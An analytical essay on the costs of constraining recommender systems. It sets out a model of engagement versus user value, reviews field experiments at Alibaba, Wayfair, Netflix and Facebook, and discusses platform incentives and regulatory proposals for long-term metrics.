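Platforms usually measure the loss from a constraint in clicks, watch time and visits, because they already record them. These metrics are a poor guide to what users lose. If people spend an hour on a feed when they meant to spend ten minutes, a constraint that helps them leave will reduce engagement, and they may be glad of it.

### When engagement and value diverge

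*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps may want the host to refill it or to take it away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

In their model, every user has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective side, which decides whether to open the app at all. The reflective side would like to leave once the content stops being worth the time, but it can do so only when an item fails to grip the impulsive side. Three numbers describe the content:

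- *value* (v) is what an item is worth to the reflective side
- *span* (q) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still gets something from continuing
- *moreishness* (p) is the probability that an item draws the impulsive side straight on to the next one.

If W is what the same time would be worth to the person elsewhere, the averages for a session are

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

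utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items that the reflective side wanted. The second covers those the person goes on to view after having had enough, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. With v at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
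| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would have a utility of −1.5, so the user stops opening the app. The platform can observe the number of items but not the utility, so it sees engagement nearly double and then collapse without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform sincerely wants to make users happy, but it still fails to because it takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

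Suppose a constraint lowers moreishness from 0.9 to 0.5. Sessions shrink from 19 items to 11, a loss of 42 per cent, while utility rises from 1 to 9. Another constraint might make the content less relevant, so people tire of it sooner. If moreishness is 0 and span falls from 0.9 to 0.8, sessions shrink from 10 items to 5, and utility falls from 10 to 5. A test that measured only engagement would show a large loss in both cases.

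Moreish content can also be better. Suppose value (v) rises with moreishness (p), so that v = 2 + 0.4p. Utility then rises from 10 to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5 before falling. Up to that peak, a platform that pursues engagement serves its users well.

The model assumes that people judge correctly whether a visit is worthwhile and that past use doesn't change what they want. It therefore leaves out people who regret using an app but keep coming back, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction.

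Since session length can't separate the two sides, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back. They assume that each session makes further visits more likely in two ways. The pull of impulse is strong at first but fades quickly, and the pull of usefulness fades slowly. The rate of visits is

μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)),

where μ is a base rate, the sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The α terms give the average number of visits that a session triggers through impulse (α₁) and usefulness (α₂), and the β terms give how fast each effect fades.

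If, for illustration, β₁ is 2 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day, 86 per cent of the visits triggered by impulse come within a day, compared with 10 per cent of those triggered by usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the timing of visits is enough to estimate the two effects separately. A platform could then recommend content that contributes to the slower effect, usefulness.

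The method was tested only on synthetic data, so nobody has shown that real visits follow this pattern. It also excludes long-term addiction, so a habit that brought someone back for years against their wishes would look like lasting value.

### Removing personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known field experiment on removing personal data, conducted with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest e-commerce platform. For half of them, the home page made recommendations without personal data such as age, past clicks and purchases. The algorithm could still use data on products and sellers, so it showed whatever was popular.

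Customers clicked on 1.1 per cent of the recommended products instead of 4.5 per cent. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, they also viewed 33.6 per cent fewer products, and the value of sales from these recommendations fell by 81.1 per cent.

Alibaba as a whole lost far less, because people could still use the search bar. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that extra searching made up for 7 per cent of the lost clicks but 52.8 per cent of the lost sales value. Purchases through search rose by 6.4 per cent. If that figure refers to the value of the purchases, search already brought in almost seven times as much as the home page, and total sales through the two channels fell by about 5 per cent.

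Customers may be no worse off for some of the lost sales. Without personal data, the home page showed about four times as many groceries and household goods, and people then searched for 20 per cent more of them. Yuan and colleagues conclude that recommendations create demand as well as meeting it. Removing a recommendation means that someone who needed a coat has to look for it, but it may also leave some people better off by sparing them impulse purchases.

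The test lasted seven hours on one day in the summer of 2019. Over a longer period, customers might have learned to search more or gone to another shop.

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a much longer experiment at Wayfair, an American furniture retailer. For two years, some of the 9 million participants saw products ranked according to their own browsing, and the others saw bestsellers first. People with personalised rankings were 10 per cent less likely to return what they bought and 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category. This is better evidence of value than clicks, because people rarely return furniture that suits them.

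To estimate the effect of a milder restriction, Korganbekova and Zuber retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of each person's browsing, roughly what Apple's Safari browser may let a shop keep. Its predictive accuracy fell by nearly half. In a shopping simulation, the benefit to consumers fell from $25 to $18. Shriver, in *Discussion of "Balancing User Privacy and Personalization"*, asked for more checks on whether such results depend on the model's assumptions.

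In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed of a short-video app in India with random posts for 2 million users and compared them with 6 million others. Over a month, time in the app fell by 35 per cent and the number of posts viewed by 14 per cent, so people spent roughly a quarter less time on each post. A random feed is a harsher restriction than a feed without profiling, which can still show popular posts.

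Users with the random feed saw, on average, 27 per cent fewer posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. Exposure fell by 49 per cent among the users who had previously seen the most of this content. But it rose from about 10 posts a month to 13 among those who had seen the least, because personalisation had been keeping such posts out of their feeds. The heaviest viewers of these posts also cut their use of the app the most and reported spending more time on other apps, so some of the engagement that the platform lost moved elsewhere, and the harm may have moved too.

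In *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, Holzleitner and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse change by adding personalisation to the app of the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*. Personalisation increased engagement, but they did not measure whether it kept subscribers.

These experiments mostly compare full personalisation with none. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compares two far more similar versions of Netflix's recommender, both of which used personal data. For 60 days in early 2025, some of 8.56 million subscribers kept a frozen version while the others received every improvement. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 per cent and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21 per cent.

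Aridor and colleagues compare this with an estimate from a model of Netflix viewing. Going back to matrix factorisation, the leading technique of ten years ago, would reduce the number of days on which people watch by 4 per cent. That technique also learns from what each person has watched, so the estimate is for a cruder use of personal data. It suggests that a service can use a much less sophisticated recommender and lose only a modest amount of viewing, at least when people pay a subscription and often arrive knowing what they want to watch.

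### Who bears the loss

On Alibaba, the number of products on the home page fell from 4 million to around 280,000, and 1,000 leading products filled 90 per cent of the places. According to CKGSB, small and medium-sized sellers lost 90 per cent of their sales from recommendations, and leading sellers lost 79 per cent. USC Marshall's article on the study, also titled *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), reports that large, well-known sellers hardly suffered, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Leading sellers still kept about twice as large a share of their recommendation sales as small and medium-sized sellers did.

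According to USC Marshall, the customers hit hardest were newer users, women and people from smaller towns. Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers coped better with poor recommendations. Newer users may therefore lose more because they depend more on what the home page shows them, even though the platform knows least about them.

At Wayfair, personalised rankings were 15 per cent more likely to place small and niche sellers' products near the top. In the simulation limited to seven days of browsing data, smaller sellers lost 8.6 per cent of their revenue and larger ones almost nothing. Shoppers who care most about price lost more than others, because they left sooner or settled for something worse. Wayfair's profit barely changed, since large sellers' goods cost less to ship. A restriction can therefore harm a platform's customers without much effect on its profit.

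As a remedy, Korganbekova and Zuber propose an algorithm that uses behaviour and internet address to guess who is using a device. In their simulation, it recovered up to 56 per cent of the loss to consumers and 73 per cent of the loss to small sellers. Shriver objects that an algorithm that recognises people so well leaves them no effective privacy, which undoes the restriction.

The Netflix results suggest that a weaker recommender would probably hurt moderately popular titles, such as a mid-sized documentary, more than films that hardly anyone has seen. Better recommendations moved viewing away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles, but nearly all of that viewing went to moderately popular ones. The less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, because too few people watch those titles for the system to learn much about them.

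### Changing the signal and keeping the data

A platform can also keep its data and rank by something other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence on this from public sources, leaked documents and a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms.

Platforms can instead ask people about particular posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms already did this. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Even so, when Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12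 per cent.

Another signal is a quality rating, such as a clickbait score, which is the same for every viewer and requires no profile. Platforms can also learn from the buttons people use to dismiss a post. Facebook found in 2022 that adding predicted dislikes to its ranking raised its "worth your time" measure by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

Predicting survey answers doesn't limit what a recommender learns about its users, because predicting whether someone will call a post worthwhile takes the same sort of model as predicting a click, and may require a better one. The answers also depend on the wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

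### Whether early losses reverse

Advocates of these changes often argue that lost engagement comes back, and two cases support them. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing some quality ratings from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they saw about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active than other users.

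The earlier clickbait example, in which a headline gains clicks at once but damages trust, shows how this can happen. Clickbait is ahead after one step, level after two and behind after that. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. YouTube's change still appeared to reduce engagement after three weeks, so a test of the usual length would probably have counted against it.

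However, the evidence for reversal is thin. Cunningham and colleagues took the YouTube result and Facebook's two-year result from books, and they give no margin of error for either. Both results also concern material that many people come to resent, such as clickbait and pages full of advertisements.

Chronological feeds show no such recovery. In one Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiments, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. *Retention*, meaning how often people choose to come back, was also lower in such experiments.

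The two patterns are compatible. Removing clickbait can rebuild trust, which brings people back, but a feed made less relevant does not become more relevant with time. It may also contain more unreliable content. In 2020, chronological ranking raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, though the feeds it was compared with also used quality ratings.

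Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

### The costs compared

The table lists these results alongside those from earlier sections. "Field" means an experiment on real users, "offline" a test on stored data, and "simulated" a test on modelled users.

| Constraint | Evidence | Change |
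|---|---|---|
| No personal data on Alibaba's home page | Field, seven hours | Home-page sales −81%, about half recovered through search |
| Random feed (Kalra) | Field, one month | Time −35% |
| Chronological feed | Field, three months | Time −20% on Facebook, −10% on Instagram |
| Seven days of history at Wayfair | Simulated | Benefit to consumers −30% |
| Differential privacy (Parsarad and Wagner) | Offline | Accuracy down by less than 10% in one recommender, more in others |
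| Hiding gender in embeddings (Yu and colleagues) | Offline | Correct suggestions −4% |
| No credit for changing users' interests | Simulated | No noticeable loss of accuracy |
| Penalty on preference change, myopic comparison | Simulated | Engagement −8% |
| Less divisive ranking (Stray and colleagues) | Field, up to six months | Daily time −22 seconds on Facebook, +19 on X |
| Demoting "trashy" videos on YouTube | Field, three months | Watch time −0.5% at three weeks, then recovered |
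| Quality ratings on Facebook | Field, two years | Posts seen about −0.4% after one month, activity higher after two years |

The rows measure different things, so their percentages do not form a ranking.

The field evidence covers the harshest restrictions on data and some mild changes to the ranking. Methods that directly limit a recommender's influence on users may reduce engagement the least, but they have been tested only in simulations. None of these studies field-tested an intermediate option, such as a feed that ignores viewing times and scrolling speed but still uses likes and follows.

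Platforms can't estimate a constraint's effect on engagement from the size of the change. In the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, the average user received about 400 videos a day, and the platform altered the ranking of at most one of them. Total use still rose by about 2 per cent.

### Why a platform might refuse

A platform funded by advertising earns more when people see more items. In the crisps example, cutting moreishness from 0.9 to 0.5 made the user nine times better off but left the platform with 42 per cent fewer items to place advertisements between. KGI adds that engagement produces data for targeting those advertisements, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use.

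Competition makes it harder for a platform to constrain its recommender alone. If an app becomes less engaging and its heaviest users move to a rival, the app loses revenue and those users may be no better off. Kalra concludes that platforms won't diversify their feeds voluntarily and that rules need to cover every platform.

The benefits of a constraint are also harder to detect than the engagement it loses. Netflix could measure a change of 0.2 per cent in viewing days. Changes in ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 survey answers in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000. A manager may therefore see a precise estimate of lost watch time but miss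 a real benefit because the survey was too small to detect it.

Concern for retention gives platforms some reason to hold back, but perhaps not much. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness varies, engagement is highest exactly where the user gets no net benefit. In the numerical example, this happens at a moreishness of about 0.91, with sessions of 20 items. A platform that knew this threshold could keep its users just short of quitting. If users instead come back less often as a service gets worse, as Agarwal and colleagues assume, the platform's concern for retention protects them better.

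Platforms sometimes accept a loss of engagement. In 2021 Facebook stopped using the likelihood that people would comment on or share a political post as a reason to promote it. Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and ethical conviction among the reasons for putting quality ahead of engagement.

### Proposals for long-term metrics

KGI wants regulation to change these incentives. Its experts define *long-term user value* as outcomes that match people's considered preferences and aspirations rather than their impulses. Platforms would have to offer at least one feed designed for long-term user value and make such a feed the default for minors. If a platform knows too little about what is good for minors in the long run, it would have to give them a non-personalised feed. Outside the United States, KGI recommends making a feed designed for long-term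 value the default for adults too.

Platforms would also have to withhold design changes from some users for at least twelve months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. Such a *holdout* would last long enough to catch a reversal like YouTube's, which appeared within three months. It might miss one like Facebook's, since the known figures show lower activity only after two years. Platforms would also have to disclose their ranking weights, their measures of long-term value and the metrics they use to judge product teams. The team metrics might matter most, because a platform could announce a long-term goal and still promote engineers for raising quarterly watch time.

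KGI advises platforms to rely more on signals that take effort and thought, such as survey answers, bookmarks and long comments. It acknowledges in its report that these signals can mislead, since someone may write a long comment in a rage or buy something on impulse. Its members did not all agree with every part of the guidance.

Holdouts have weaknesses too. A holdout that covers a year of changes, like Netflix's shorter version, measures their combined effect and can't show which change caused the harm. Like the feed experiments described earlier, it also misses how creators respond. People in the holdout go without improvements for a year, including safety measures unless the rules exempt them.

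The hardest problem is choosing what to measure. KGI would let each platform select its own metrics of long-term value as long as it publishes them, and a platform could select retention. A user who had tried all year to quit the app and failed would then count as a success in a twelve-month holdout. To distinguish such users from satisfied ones, the platform would have to survey them regularly, and in large enough numbers for their answers to show up in the results.
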